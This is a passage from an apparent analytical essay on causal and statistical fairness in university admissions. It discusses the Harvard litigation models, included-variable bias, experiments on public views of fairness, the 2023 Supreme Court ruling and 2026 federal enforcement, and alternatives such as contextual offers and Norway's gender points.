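The two experts also disagreed about which applicants to compare. Arcidiacono and colleagues leave out athletes, alumni children and the other preferred groups because Harvard treats them differently. For example, among applicants in the bottom tenth by academic record, Harvard admitted over 6% of white applicants with family or donor connections and no white applicants without them. Card replies that all applicants compete for the same places, and that a preference helps an applicant but doesn't guarantee admission.

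Adding most of these applicants to the model makes little difference to the estimated penalty. Without them, treating typical Asian Americans as white would raise their admission rate from 5.2% to 6.2%. If the model includes children of alumni or staff, and applicants connected to donors, the rate would rise to 6.1%.

The preferences themselves may matter more than how a model handles them. *Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same case, reports that over 43% of the white students admitted to Harvard belonged to a preferred group, compared with less than 16% of the Asian Americans. Ending the preference for either athletes or alumni children would raise the number of Asian Americans admitted by more than 4%.

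Neither expert's main estimate of the penalty includes the effect of race through family connections to Harvard. Arcidiacono leaves out the preferred groups, and Card compares applicants who have the same connections. These choices make sense if the question is whether staff treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because of race. But race also affects who has a parent who went to Harvard, and a university that considers it unfair for race to affect admission in this way would have to count that effect.

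Parents' occupations raise the more practical problem of inconsistent data. Card controls for them because staff considered them and because they are the most detailed information in the records about an applicant's social background. Arcidiacono objects that the categories changed from year to year. Between two successive classes, the number of fathers recorded as unemployed fell from 1,300 to 5, which must be a change in the coding. This inconsistency makes parents' occupations a poor control even if everyone agrees that they are admissible.

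Both experts held the applicant's intended major fixed, as in the papers on Berkeley. They disagreed only about whether to hold the intended career fixed too. Arcidiacono and colleagues explain that if Harvard wants a balance of subjects, applicants who want to study the humanities are more valuable in years when there are few of them. The invented university likewise gave extra points for engineering because it had places to fill. If Asian Americans more often apply for crowded subjects, they lose some places, and neither model counts that loss as discrimination.

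### Leaving out too much or too little

The disputes at Berkeley and Harvard are both about which attributes to hold fixed when comparing applicants. Leaving out an attribute that legitimately affects the decision can create an apparent disparity, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The legal scholar Ian Ayres uses the term included-variable bias for the opposite error, in which holding fixed an attribute that should not have counted can hide a real disparity.

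Suppose 40% of white applicants and 30% of Asian American applicants receive a high personal rating. A university admits 20% of applicants with a high rating and 2% of the others, whatever their race. It therefore admits 9.2% of white applicants and 7.4% of Asian American applicants. The overall gap is 1.8 percentage points, but an analyst who compares applicants with the same rating finds no gap.

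The comparison that includes the rating gives zero, and the one that omits it gives 1.8. The right answer is zero if the ratings are fair, 1.8 if the whole difference in ratings is prejudice, and 0.9, which neither comparison gives, if half of it is. The admissions records are identical in all three cases.

Ayres illustrates the danger of including too many variables with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, although the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job. An analyst who compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, because that comparison leaves out the effect of the diploma requirement, which the employees were challenging.

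In admissions, a mathematics score could work the same way as the diploma. If a literature department requires a high score that its students never need, comparing women and men with equal scores would hide the harm to women.

### Comparing applicants by their predicted results

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to avoid both errors. (In American law, "disparate impact" means an unjustified effect on a group, whether or not anyone intended it.) Ayres had suggested including doubtful attributes and limiting their weight to a justifiable level, but Jung and colleagues think such limits are hard to set in practice. Their method counts each attribute only as far as it helps predict what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

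They apply it to 2.2 million occasions between 2008 and 2011 when police in New York stopped a pedestrian. Officers could then frisk the person for weapons. The method has three steps:

1. Use everything in the records, including race, to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon.
2. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated chance.
3. Check how much the result could change if officers had noticed something that is missing from the records.

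The second step fits this equation:

log-odds of a frisk = θ(group) + g(estimated chance of a weapon)

The function g describes how officers respond to the chance of a weapon, and θ is the remaining difference between groups. The table shows each group's odds of being frisked relative to the odds for white pedestrians.

| Held fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
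| All recorded attributes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated chance of a weapon, and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Holding everything fixed makes the racial disparity in frisking look small because officers often reacted to behavior such as "furtive movements", which is related to race but is a poor sign of a weapon. Adjusting only for the chance of a weapon makes the disparity larger than with no adjustment, because the white people whom police stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon (2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people), yet officers frisked them less often.

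In the third step, Jung and colleagues still found the disparities after assuming that officers had seen some unrecorded sign that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

The method measures the effects of a practice, not its motives. In a simulation based on the same records, officers ignored race, but Black pedestrians still had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked at the same level of risk. Finding out whether Harvard's staff were prejudiced would require other evidence.

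A university could use the method by predicting how well each applicant would do and then comparing the admission rates of women and men with equal predictions. The personal rating would count only to the extent that it predicted success, so an analyst would not have to decide whether it was admissible. The method applies the view that an attribute may count if it is relevant to the purpose of the places, and it tests relevance statistically.

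However, the method does not undo unequal preparation. If women had worse mathematics teaching and get lower marks at university as a result, their predicted marks will be lower, and a lower admission rate will count as justified under the method. The method would rule out only a score that understates how well they will do.

Jung and colleagues chose frisks because they have a clear purpose and a well-measured outcome, which is whether the officer finds a weapon. Harvard wants good students, future leaders and a varied class, and no single outcome measures all of these. An analyst can also control for other legitimate aims, but Jung and colleagues warn that this may reintroduce included-variable bias.

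Whether an admissions method seems biased can also depend on the outcome used to judge it. Marini and colleagues found that women earn higher first-year grades than their SAT scores predict. If first-year grades are the goal, a college that admits women and men with equal scores at equal rates may be treating women too harshly. If the goal is to produce engineers, and women more often leave the profession, the same college could appear to favour women. A college also sees results only for the students it admits, so it has to assume that similar rejected applicants would have done about as well.

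An unfair outcome measure is a more serious problem than an incomplete one. In the earlier example of women who leave engineering because other students harass them, the method would allow a lower admission rate for women, even though the department is to blame for the difference.

Berkeley would face a similar difficulty if it used completed degrees as its goal. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell wrote that women tended to apply to fields where fewer students finished. The method would therefore count the lower admission rates in those fields as at least partly justified. But those fields were also less well funded, and students who run out of money are less likely to finish. If lack of money was the reason fewer students finished, the university could have raised the predicted completion rates by paying for more of the students' studies.

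## What people judge fair in surveys and experiments

Admissions records can't show which attributes ought to count, so many researchers leave that decision to society. Plečko and Bareinboim's rule for predictions depends on which paths are admissible, and they say that social consensus and the law usually decide this. Experiments suggest that people nearly agree about some effects but not others. Most of these experiments concern pay, bail or family background, so they apply to corrections for sex only by analogy.

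### Rewarding effort that circumstances discouraged

*Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) tested whether people make allowances for someone who worked less because of unequal incentives. Andre hired American workers online to look up email addresses, and a lottery set their pay at 50 or 10 cents per task. Workers completed an average of 16.8 tasks at the high rate and 5.0 at the low rate.

Then 653 American adults, whom Andre calls spectators, divided the earnings of pairs of workers, one on the high rate and one on the low rate. Some judged workers who had learned their rates before starting, so the low rate could have discouraged one of them. Others judged workers who had learned their rates only after finishing, so both had faced the same prospects while working. Both groups judged the same seven splits of the work, from one worker doing everything to the other doing everything.

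Spectators gave the low-paid worker 43.6% of the money on average when he had known his pay rate and 44.1% when he had not. If they had allowed for discouragement, they would have given him more when he had known it. The study was large enough to rule out an allowance of more than 0.8 percentage points.

Spectators did compensate him for the low rate itself. He would have had 31.9% without redistribution and 50% if they had paid strictly by tasks completed, and they made up about two-thirds of the difference. In a causal graph, the rate affects earnings both directly and through effort. The spectators removed much of the direct effect and left the effect through effort, so they made a selective correction with effort as the admissible mediator.

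They knew the rate affected effort. On average, they guessed that workers would do 3.46 times as many tasks for the high rate, and the true figure was 3.33. Reminding another group of this effect just before they decided made no difference.

That is discouraging for a university that hopes to justify its corrections with a statistical model, because the model also estimates an average effect. Suppose the low-paid worker completed 15 tasks and the other 35. Under the formula for correcting test scores, the average difference of 11.8 tasks would be added to his 15, and he would get 43% of the money. Spectators gave him about 26% when the two workers had faced the same prospects, and Andre found that his share was not significantly different when their prospects had differed.

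Spectators did respond when they knew what the particular worker would have done. In another experiment, with 945 American adults, Andre had new workers commit in advance to how many tasks they would do at each pay rate. Some spectators learned that the low-paid worker would have done as many tasks as the other worker if he had been paid the high rate, and others learned that he would have done no more than he did. The first group gave him 9.7 percentage points more. A university can't learn how interested an applicant would have been in engineering after a different childhood, because she can't commit to that in advance.

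Even with this information, spectators disagreed. Andre fitted a statistical model to their decisions and estimated how many held each of four views. The table applies each view to two workers who earned $19 between them. One completed 35 tasks at the high rate, and the other completed 15 at the low rate but would also have completed 35 at the high rate.

| View | Share of participants | Low-paid worker's money | Nearest policy in admissions |
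|---|---|---|---|
| Reward what each worker did | 40% | $5.70 | Selective correction |
| Reward what each would have done on equal terms | 28% | $9.50 | Full correction |
| Leave earnings as they are (libertarian) | 16% | $1.50 | No correction |
| Pay both the same (egalitarian) | 15% | $9.50 | None, since effort does not count |

The first view resembles Barry's and the second Roemer's. About 84% of participants held a view under which the lottery alone should not determine pay, a near-consensus against the direct effect. But only 28% wanted to correct for the lottery's effect on effort, the kind of effect on which a university most needs guidance.

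These shares also depend on the situation. In further experiments, more people rewarded workers for what they would have done on equal terms if the unequal rates had arisen unfairly, for example because one worker had selfishly taken the high rate. More people also did this when they had an unexpected $20 bonus to hand out. People might therefore accept a correction more readily if a university created new places for it than if it took places from other applicants, though Andre did not test this.

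Andre also asked 1,222 American adults to divide money between two people in each of three invented stories. In the first, a Black employee doesn't work hard for a promotion because the boss is racist and has never promoted anyone who isn't white. A white colleague works hard and gets a $10,000 bonus. In the second, one man grew up poor and never worked hard, while the other grew up rich and worked hard. In the third, a software developer with a large inheritance founds a company, and one without an inheritance takes a job.

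| Story | Disadvantaged person's share at the start | Average share people gave him | Average share if he would have made the other man's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist boss | 0% | 14% | 28% |
| Poverty | 17% | 24% | 28% |
| Company founder | 20% | 33% | 36% |

In a separate survey, Andre asked 601 Americans to judge one story each. Of those who read about the racist boss, 81% called the circumstances unfair, yet 96% thought it fair that the two employees' different choices led to different outcomes.

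A girl whose teachers discourage her from engineering is in a similar position to the Black employee, and many people would probably hold her responsible for her choice. But the employee worked less, while a woman who chooses literature may work as hard as any engineer, so someone who wants to reward effort has no obvious reason to rank her lower. Andre also leaves open whether people overlook the circumstances that shape skills, a question that matters more for test scores.

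### Luck, choice and difficulty

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden ran a similar experiment in the United States and Norway for *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking* (2025), a later study of MBA students, describes the design. Spectators from nationally representative samples divided $6 between a winner and a loser who had both checked and corrected data online. Some judged a case where the winner had been lucky, and others a case where the winner had done better work. Americans and Norwegians differed significantly in what they judged fair, so a university can't assume that a consensus in one country holds in another.

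According to Andre, this experiment classed 37.5% of Americans as meritocrats, people who accept inequality that comes from merit but not from luck. Andre's own figure, the sum of the first two views in the table, is about 70%. Andre attributes the difference to the earlier spectators knowing only which worker had produced more, while the later ones knew exactly how much each had done. If Andre is right, the share of meritocrats depends partly on how much researchers tell people.

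Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show how limited information can make someone who holds one view of fairness act as if she held another. Suppose a spectator wants to reward merit but doesn't know whether the winner was better or just lucky. If she ignores the evidence that winning provides, she divides the money equally, as an egalitarian would. If she ignores how often luck decides the result, she lets the winner keep everything, as a libertarian would. Two members of an admissions committee could likewise agree about fairness and still vote differently on an applicant with a high score when they don't know how much coaching the applicant had.

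*Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on risk-taking in which many participants cared only whether everyone had started with the same opportunities. But most favoured some redistribution afterwards, and many treated inequality due to luck differently from inequality due to choices. These findings held for both people with their own money at stake and impartial spectators.

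People may hold someone responsible for a result even if that person had little choice. Andre cites later work by Cappelen and others in which choosing between identical alternatives could make a result seem deserved. By that standard, people might see a girl's decision to apply for literature as her own even if her school had never offered physics.

Drucker's experiment is closer to the case of unequal preparation. Some participants had a harder version of a tedious task, so they could try as hard as the others and still produce less, like a student with a worse teacher. A significant share of participants compensated them, but most accepted the unequal pay that resulted from performance. So correcting for preparation doesn't have clear majority support here either, although a harder task is a much milder disadvantage than years of poor schooling.

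Some people may also prefer not to know whether others had equal opportunities. In Dong and Huang (2022), participants divided money between two people. They could first find out, with some effort, whether the two had had unequal opportunities, but a substantial number declined to.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports early surveys on which attributes people think a program may use. In 2017, the researchers asked 576 people online about a program that helps judges in Broward County, Florida, decide whom to release on bail. They asked whether it was fair for the program to use each of ten kinds of information, including current charges, friends' arrests, neighbourhood safety and school grades. Most participants thought it unfair to use five of the ten, and there was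 no clear consensus on several.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked people to rate each kind of information on eight properties, such as whether it is relevant, reliable, private or a matter of choice. In a pilot survey, participants cited relevance in 74% of their explanations. A single rule predicted from a person's ratings whether that person would call the information fair to use, with more than 85% accuracy. Two properties did not significantly improve the predictions: whether the information results from belonging to a group such as a race, and whether using it would widen gaps between groups. Causal fairness methods mainly address the first of these.

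Since one rule fitted almost everyone, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people weigh the properties in similar ways and disagree mostly about the facts, such as whether an attribute causes crime. If they are right, a university could measure how much of a score gap comes from coaching and expect much of the disagreement to disappear.

Andre's results make that less likely, because the spectators who knew exactly what a worker would have done still fell into several groups with different views. People may also fit their view of the facts to their verdict. Someone who dislikes the use of friends' arrests may be quicker to call them irrelevant. The rule would then predict the verdict well without explaining it.

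The survey asked only whether a program may use an attribute. Someone who considers test scores fair to use might still want a university to correct them first.

### Admissions officers who learn more about a school

In *Increasing Admission of Low-Income Students in Engineering*, Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues (2016) tested whether admissions officers judge applicants differently when they know more about the applicants' schools. They gave 311 American officers three invented applications to engineering programmes. Every officer saw the parents' education and the school's graduation rate. About half also saw details such as the number of advanced courses at the school, its average test scores and the applicant's rank there. These officers were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely than the others to recommend admitting the applicant from a disadvantaged family and school.

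All the officers could already tell that this applicant was disadvantaged, so the details must have changed how they read his record. Andre, by contrast, found that reminders had no effect, possibly because his reminder described workers in general, while a rank within a school describes the particular applicant.

In a second experiment, reported in *Contextualizing the SAT*, Bastedo, Glasener and colleagues (2019) asked 321 American admissions officers to judge four invented applicants, and showed half of the officers the median SAT scores for each applicant's school and postcode. Officers at the most competitive colleges judged one disadvantaged applicant with 660 in mathematics at a school with a median of 450, and one advantaged applicant with 720 at a school with a median of 600. The researchers expected the medians to help only disadvantaged applicants, but officers who saw them were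 more likely to accept both kinds, perhaps because both applicants had scored above their schools' medians. The officers could also accept as many applicants as they liked. With a fixed number of places, information that makes everyone look better may not change who gets in.

In the largest experiment, reported in *Admitting Students in Context* (Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, 2022), staff at eight American universities re-read more than 18,000 past applications, most of them from borderline candidates. A random selection of the applications came with a dashboard that rated the disadvantages of the applicant's school and neighbourhood. On average, the dashboard did not increase how much staff favoured applicants from disadvantaged places. There is weak evidence that it had a small effect at the universities that rely less on formulas.

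With or without the dashboard, readers favoured disadvantaged applicants more than the universities had in the original decisions. Bastedo and colleagues think a briefing before the experiment drew readers' attention to applicants' backgrounds, and they point out that readers did not have to find money for financial aid. Approval of a correction in an experiment may therefore overstate what a university will do when the correction costs money.

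In the original decisions, applicants from the most disadvantaged surroundings had a 56% chance of admission, compared with 47% for applicants with similar test scores from the least disadvantaged surroundings. Officers thus already seem to accept some correction for unequal preparation in practice. The experiments provide no comparable evidence about interests, because every applicant in the first was a white man who wanted to study engineering, and every applicant in the second was a white woman who planned to study social science.

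### What agreement could justify

Suppose 90% of a country's adults wanted universities to correct test scores and leave interests alone. A public university would have a good reason to do so, because taxpayers and applicants, including those who lost places, would be more likely to see its decisions as legitimate. A university that went against such a large majority would owe the public a fuller explanation.

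But the majority could be wrong. If someone thinks the racist boss wronged the Black employee, learning that 96% of respondents called the outcome fair gives them little reason to reconsider. Universities once excluded women, and the public widely supported that too. Agreement is more persuasive when people know the relevant facts and have heard the objections, but few survey respondents have had to answer an applicant who would lose a place under the policy they prefer.

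Public opinion may be more useful for choosing between remedies. Andre expects people who reward actual choices to support equalising circumstances in advance, even if they oppose compensating anyone afterwards. These views are consistent because improving physics teaching for girls doesn't require guessing what a particular girl would have chosen. A university that paid for such teaching might win over people who would object to extra points, although the teaching wouldn't help the women applying this year.

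## What the law and admissions offices permit

American universities may no longer correct scores by race, however good their evidence that preparation was unequal. Universities in several countries make allowances for unequal preparation, but they base these on an applicant's school or neighbourhood. Norway gives women extra points in some engineering programmes, which offsets a difference in who applies.

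### What the 2023 ruling forbids

Until 2023, American universities could consider race as one factor among many in admissions. *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) traces this permission to a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down racial quotas but accepted that the benefits of a diverse student body could justify some use of race. The Court withdrew the permission in June 2023, when it ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

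Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion in *Students for Fair Admissions v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, which Barnett and Blackman (2023) abridge for law students. He objected that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, that preferring some applicants disadvantages others when places are limited, that racial categories rest on stereotypes, and that the programmes had no end point.

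These objections apply directly to a correction based on group averages. If one racial group averages 80 points and another averages 84, race alone determines who gets the four extra points, whatever teaching a particular applicant had. A university could reply that it is undoing an effect of race, not rewarding anyone for it, but the Court allows racial remedies only for specific violations of the law. Most unequal schooling counts as discrimination in society at large, which does not qualify.

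In terms of the causal graph, the ruling removes the direct effect of race and leaves the indirect effects in place. Wang, Sridhar and Blei's "equal opportunity" predictor does roughly the same. Using their "affirmative action" predictor to correct for race would now be unlawful.

The opinion still lets universities consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives. As Bloem and colleagues quote it, the discussion must be "concretely tied to a quality of character or unique ability" that the applicant could contribute. Roberts also warned universities not to use essays to rebuild the system that the Court had struck down.

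Suppose two Black applicants both score 85 after equally poor mathematics teaching. One writes that a counsellor kept her out of the advanced class because of her race, and that she then taught herself calculus. The other writes about chess. The formula would give each four points. Under the ruling, a university can give the first applicant credit for her determination, but not for the score she would have had with better teaching. The second gets nothing for her poor teaching. Essays give better evidence about the individual than a group average does, but relying on them favours applicants who know how to tell such a story, some of whom pay for help.

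### Business necessity and the end of federal enforcement

The term "business necessity" comes from disparate-impact law, which applies even to rules that treat everyone alike. Once someone shows that a rule has unequal effects, the institution must show that it needs the rule for a legitimate purpose. It can still lose if another rule would serve the purpose with less harm.

If a literature department's mathematics requirement excluded more Black applicants than white ones, the department would have to either show that its students need the mathematics or drop the requirement for everyone.

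So the law distinguishes between effects much as the causal methods do, but it changes the rule rather than the applicant's score. Since 1991, a federal statute has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex, so an employer who used the correction formula on a hiring test would break that law.

In education, the disparate-impact standard came from regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies, as far as the law allowed, to stop relying on disparate impact. The Education Department repealed its own rules on 23 July 2026, as Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) report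 in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*.

According to Walsh (2026), the department went further in August, telling schools that even considering data on the racially disparate impact of their discipline policies violates federal law. A spokesperson quoted in *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026) accused earlier administrations of pressing schools to discipline students differently by race. Critics expect the change to make discrimination easier to get away with.

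The literature department therefore no longer has to justify its mathematics requirement to the Education Department. It can still drop the requirement on the grounds that its students don't need mathematics. If it says it is doing so to get a different racial mix, it risks the kind of accusation that several universities faced in 2026.

### Accusations about stand-ins for race

On 6 August 2026 the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of using essays and family background as substitutes for race. Its letter, *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), quotes promises in internal messages to "work even harder" to recruit a racially diverse class. It also cites guidance telling reviewers to consider weaker academic records in light of factors such as whether an applicant's parents went to college. The department also objects to a passage that lets reviewers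 consider how race affected an applicant's life, which uses almost the same words as the Supreme Court's opinion.

The letter also gives median scores on the law school entrance exam, which runs from 120 to 180.

| Applicants | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, 2024 | 164 | 170 | 172 | 173 |
| Admitted, 2025 | 166 | 171 | 173 | 173 |
| Rejected, 2024 | not given | not given | 167 | 168 |
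| Rejected, 2025 | not given | not given | 168 | 169 |

The department calculates that in 2025 a Black applicant was more than three times as likely to get in as an Asian applicant with similar exam scores and college grades. Like the models in the Harvard case, this comparison depends on which factors it controls for. It leaves out essays, work experience and parents' education, so it could show a gap at a school that ignored race but strongly preferred applicants whose parents had not been to college. The letter says that race-neutral factors cannot explain the gap, but it reports no model that includes them. Still, such a preference would have to be very strong to explain a difference of seven points or more between the Black and Asian medians.

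Duke said it was reviewing the letter and was committed to following the law, according to ABC News' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *DOJ Investigation of Duke Law School* lists no court in the matter, so no judge has reviewed the agency's findings.

The same is true of several other findings. The Justice Department accused the medical schools of Yale and the University of California, Los Angeles, of racial discrimination in May, and that of the University of California, Davis, in June. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the Los Angeles school's reply that it admits students on merit after reviewing each applicant. By the end of August the department had also accused George Washington University, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in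 admissions* (2026). In September the federal health department accused Duke's medical school of using "race-revealing proxies" (HHS, 2026). In its announcement about Davis, the Justice Department said its policy is to negotiate first and sue if that fails (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

A causal graph can't settle these disputes, because it doesn't show a policy's purpose. Suppose two law schools give the same weight to having parents who did not go to college. One does so to help poorer families, and the other to admit more Black students. Race affects admission along the same path and by the same amount at both schools, but the Justice Department's argument counts against only the second school, because it depends on the policy's purpose.

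The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that many race-neutral policies have a racial purpose because universities adjust them to keep their previous racial balance. Such adjustments can also harm disadvantaged applicants. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* examines the University of California, Los Angeles, which was under a state ban on racial preferences when it changed its admissions process in 2006, after protests about low minority enrolment. The new process raised the minority share of admitted students by about three percentage points. But within every racial group, applicants with high test scores, low incomes and less educated parents became less likely to get in.

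### What courts have decided

In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective school in Virginia. The school had replaced its entrance exam with a system that reserves places for the best students from each middle school, partly to diversify its intake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The appeals court also covers North Carolina, where Duke is. Its decision would help Duke if the law school had used only neutral criteria, but not if staff had used essays to find out applicants' race and then favoured some races.

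The rulings on the administration's own campaign have mostly concerned procedure:

- In August 2025 a judge struck down an Education Department letter that had threatened the funding of institutions with diversity programmes, including some race-neutral ones. The department dropped its appeal in January 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that it can still press the same view through investigations, and that many schools have already changed their policies.
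- In April 2026 another judge blocked a federal survey of admissions by race and sex, first for public universities in 17 states and then for 178 more colleges. Bloomberg Law's *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (2026) quotes the judge's description of a "rushed and chaotic" introduction. The judge thought that the government probably had the authority to collect the data, according to the Associated Press' *Judge halts Trump effort requiring colleges to show they aren't considering race*.
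- On 2 November 2026 a third judge dismissed the Justice Department's suit for Harvard's admissions records, because the department had skipped required steps. As Rahman (2026) reports in *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*, the department can file again, and the judge did not decide whether Harvard had discriminated.

Universities also have less official advice than before. The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reports that the documents withdrawn by early November included guidance for colleges on race-conscious admissions. Withdrawing guidance does not change the 2023 opinion, so the passage on essays still stands. In a nonbinding memo from July 2025, the Justice Department takes a narrower view of what is lawful. The law firm Nelson Mullins argues in *Misguidance* that parts of the memo misstate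 the law.

### Admissions without race

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, a 2019 paper on how programs can reveal or reduce bias, simulates three ways of selecting students while keeping the share of those admitted who would earn low college grades at 14%. A program that ignored race, the only one of the three that a university could now lawfully use, admitted a class that was 7% Black. One that first equalised the groups' average school records, much as a full correction does, reached 11%. A program allowed to use race in its predictions reached 19%, because the same school record can predict different college grades in different groups.

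Lee, Harvey and colleagues, in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, studied 59,833 applications to a selective engineering-focused university that uses a program to decide which applications staff should read first. They trained versions of the program on three years of decisions and used them to rank the fourth year's applicants. The table shows who ranked in the top fifth.

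| Information removed | Underrepresented minorities | Low-income | First in family to attend college |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% | 27% |
| Race and ethnicity | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% |
| Everything applicants cannot control | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Removing race from the program raised the average test score of the top fifth by the equivalent of about 10 SAT points. Removing the intended major hardly changed the racial mix, though that version of the program still had race as an input. Lee and colleagues count both major and test scores as things applicants can control. A university that corrects test scores but not interests would agree with them only about major.

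They also trained each version 1,000 times on slightly different samples of the same records. Only 9% of applicants ranked consistently in the top fifth, and only 5% did when race was removed. For many strong applicants, random variation in training could therefore matter as much as a small correction to a score.

Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, studied a much wider range of colleges. They modelled admissions from 2012 to 2020 using self-reported data from nearly 550,000 applicants, then calculated what would have happened if colleges had treated everyone as white. At less selective colleges, which enrol more than three-quarters of students, hardly anything would have changed. The next table compares their result for the most selective colleges with other estimates and with actual enrolment in 2024,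 the first year after the ruling.

| Source | Setting | Fall in minority share |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono and colleagues, as cited by Sirolly and colleagues | Admission to Harvard | 72% for Black and 51% for Hispanic students |
| Lee and colleagues | Top-ranked applicants at one university | 62% |
| Sirolly and colleagues | Admission to the 37 most selective colleges | 38% for Black and 27% for Hispanic students |
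| Bloem and colleagues | Actual enrolment at highly selective colleges | 18% |

Bloem and colleagues linked the records of more than 12 million test-takers to college enrolment data, and used states that had already banned racial preferences as a comparison. The 18% fall amounts to four or five percentage points. High-achieving minority students were up to 10 percentage points less likely to enter a highly selective college than the year before, and more of them went to less selective ones. The share of students from lower-income neighbourhoods at highly selective colleges rose by about one percentage point.

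The actual fall was smaller than the modelled fall, but the two are not fully comparable because they cover different groups of colleges and enrolment also depends on where students choose to go. Sirolly and colleagues also warn that their estimate includes preferences for unrecorded traits that correlate with race, such as family income, and assumes that colleges change nothing else. In practice, colleges could recruit in new places or give more weight to hardship. Some may also have used race covertly, as the Justice Department alleges, but enrolment totals are not enough to tell that apart from lawful changes.

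### Correcting for the school instead of the group

British universities correct for unequal preparation through contextual offers, which ask for lower grades from applicants from disadvantaged schools or neighbourhoods and those who have been in care. The reduction is typically one or two grades, so a course that normally requires AAA at A-level, the exams English pupils take at 18, might accept ABB.

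This policy is close to the correction in Wang, Sridhar and Blei's algorithm, since everyone who meets the criteria gets the same reduction. It also doesn't correct for differences in interests, because applicants get the lower offer for the subject they chose. But the policy defines the group by school or postcode, so girls and boys at the same school get the same offer, even if a teacher there neglects the girls.

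The accuracy argument gives this practice mixed support. In 2014 England's higher education funding council compared students with the same A-level grades. It found that those from state schools earned better degrees than those from private schools, but those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods did worse than others. A university that selected students only on their predicted degree results would therefore lower its grade requirements for some kinds of disadvantage and not for others.

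In the United States, the College Board offered Landscape, a successor to the kind of dashboard that Bastedo and colleagues tested. It showed admissions officers information about an applicant's school and neighbourhood, such as typical incomes and the use of advanced courses, but not the applicant's race. It added no points, so officers decided for themselves what a score of 660 meant at a particular school. The College Board ended Landscape in September 2025, citing changing federal and state policy on the use of demographic and geographic information. In its memo less than two months earlier, the Justice Department had named geographic targeting as a possible stand-in for race.

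The "top percent" plans in Texas and California rank students within their own high schools, and those near the top qualify for a place at a public university. This is Roemer's method with the school as the circumstance, since it compares students only with others who had similar teaching. Bloem and colleagues report that such plans restored some, but not all, of the minority enrolment lost through state bans on racial preferences.

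### Extra points for women

Norway's admissions rules have long given women one or two extra points in certain engineering programmes. Men have received extra points in some programmes where they are the minority, such as veterinary medicine. An applicant's basic score is the average school grade multiplied by ten, with a maximum of 60, so two points equal a fifth of a grade.

Norwegian girls leave school with better grades than boys on average, so the points can't be making up for lower scores. The points are a response to how few women apply, which in the running example would be attributed to interest and left uncorrected. The reason for the points is closer to Anderson's case for integration. The table shows whether each policy would give a woman an advantage over a man from the same school.

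| Policy | Applying for literature | Applying for engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting women's scores for preparation | Yes | Yes |
| Norwegian gender points | No | Yes |
| Contextual offer | No | No |

European Union law restricts preferences of this kind but does not ban them. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred an equally qualified woman for a job where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer also had to consider reasons specific to the male candidate. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that put a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better qualified man.

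Extra points look more like the Swedish rule, because they are automatic and can put a woman ahead of a man with better grades. But these cases were about jobs. In *Badeck*, also decided in 2000, the court let a German state reserve half of certain training places for women, partly because the places offered a chance to qualify rather than a job, and people could train elsewhere. That reasoning is more favourable to gender points for admission to engineering degrees. Norway is outside the EU but follows many of its rules, and a related court ruled in 2003 that the University of Oslo could not reserve academic posts for women.

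*Abrahamsson* also raises the question of what "better qualified" means. A university could argue that correcting for coaching in test technique is only a way to measure both applicants properly. A correction for better mathematics teaching would be much harder to defend, because a man who learned more from that teaching is now better qualified.

American courts are less strict about sex than about race, but they still require evidence of a disadvantage. In *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that a state nursing school could not exclude men to compensate women for discrimination, because women already earned nearly all the nursing degrees in the state. A public university that wanted to correct women's mathematics scores would have to show that women had worse preparation. The SAT survey would provide little evidence of this, since nearly equal shares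 of women and men had taken a coaching course.
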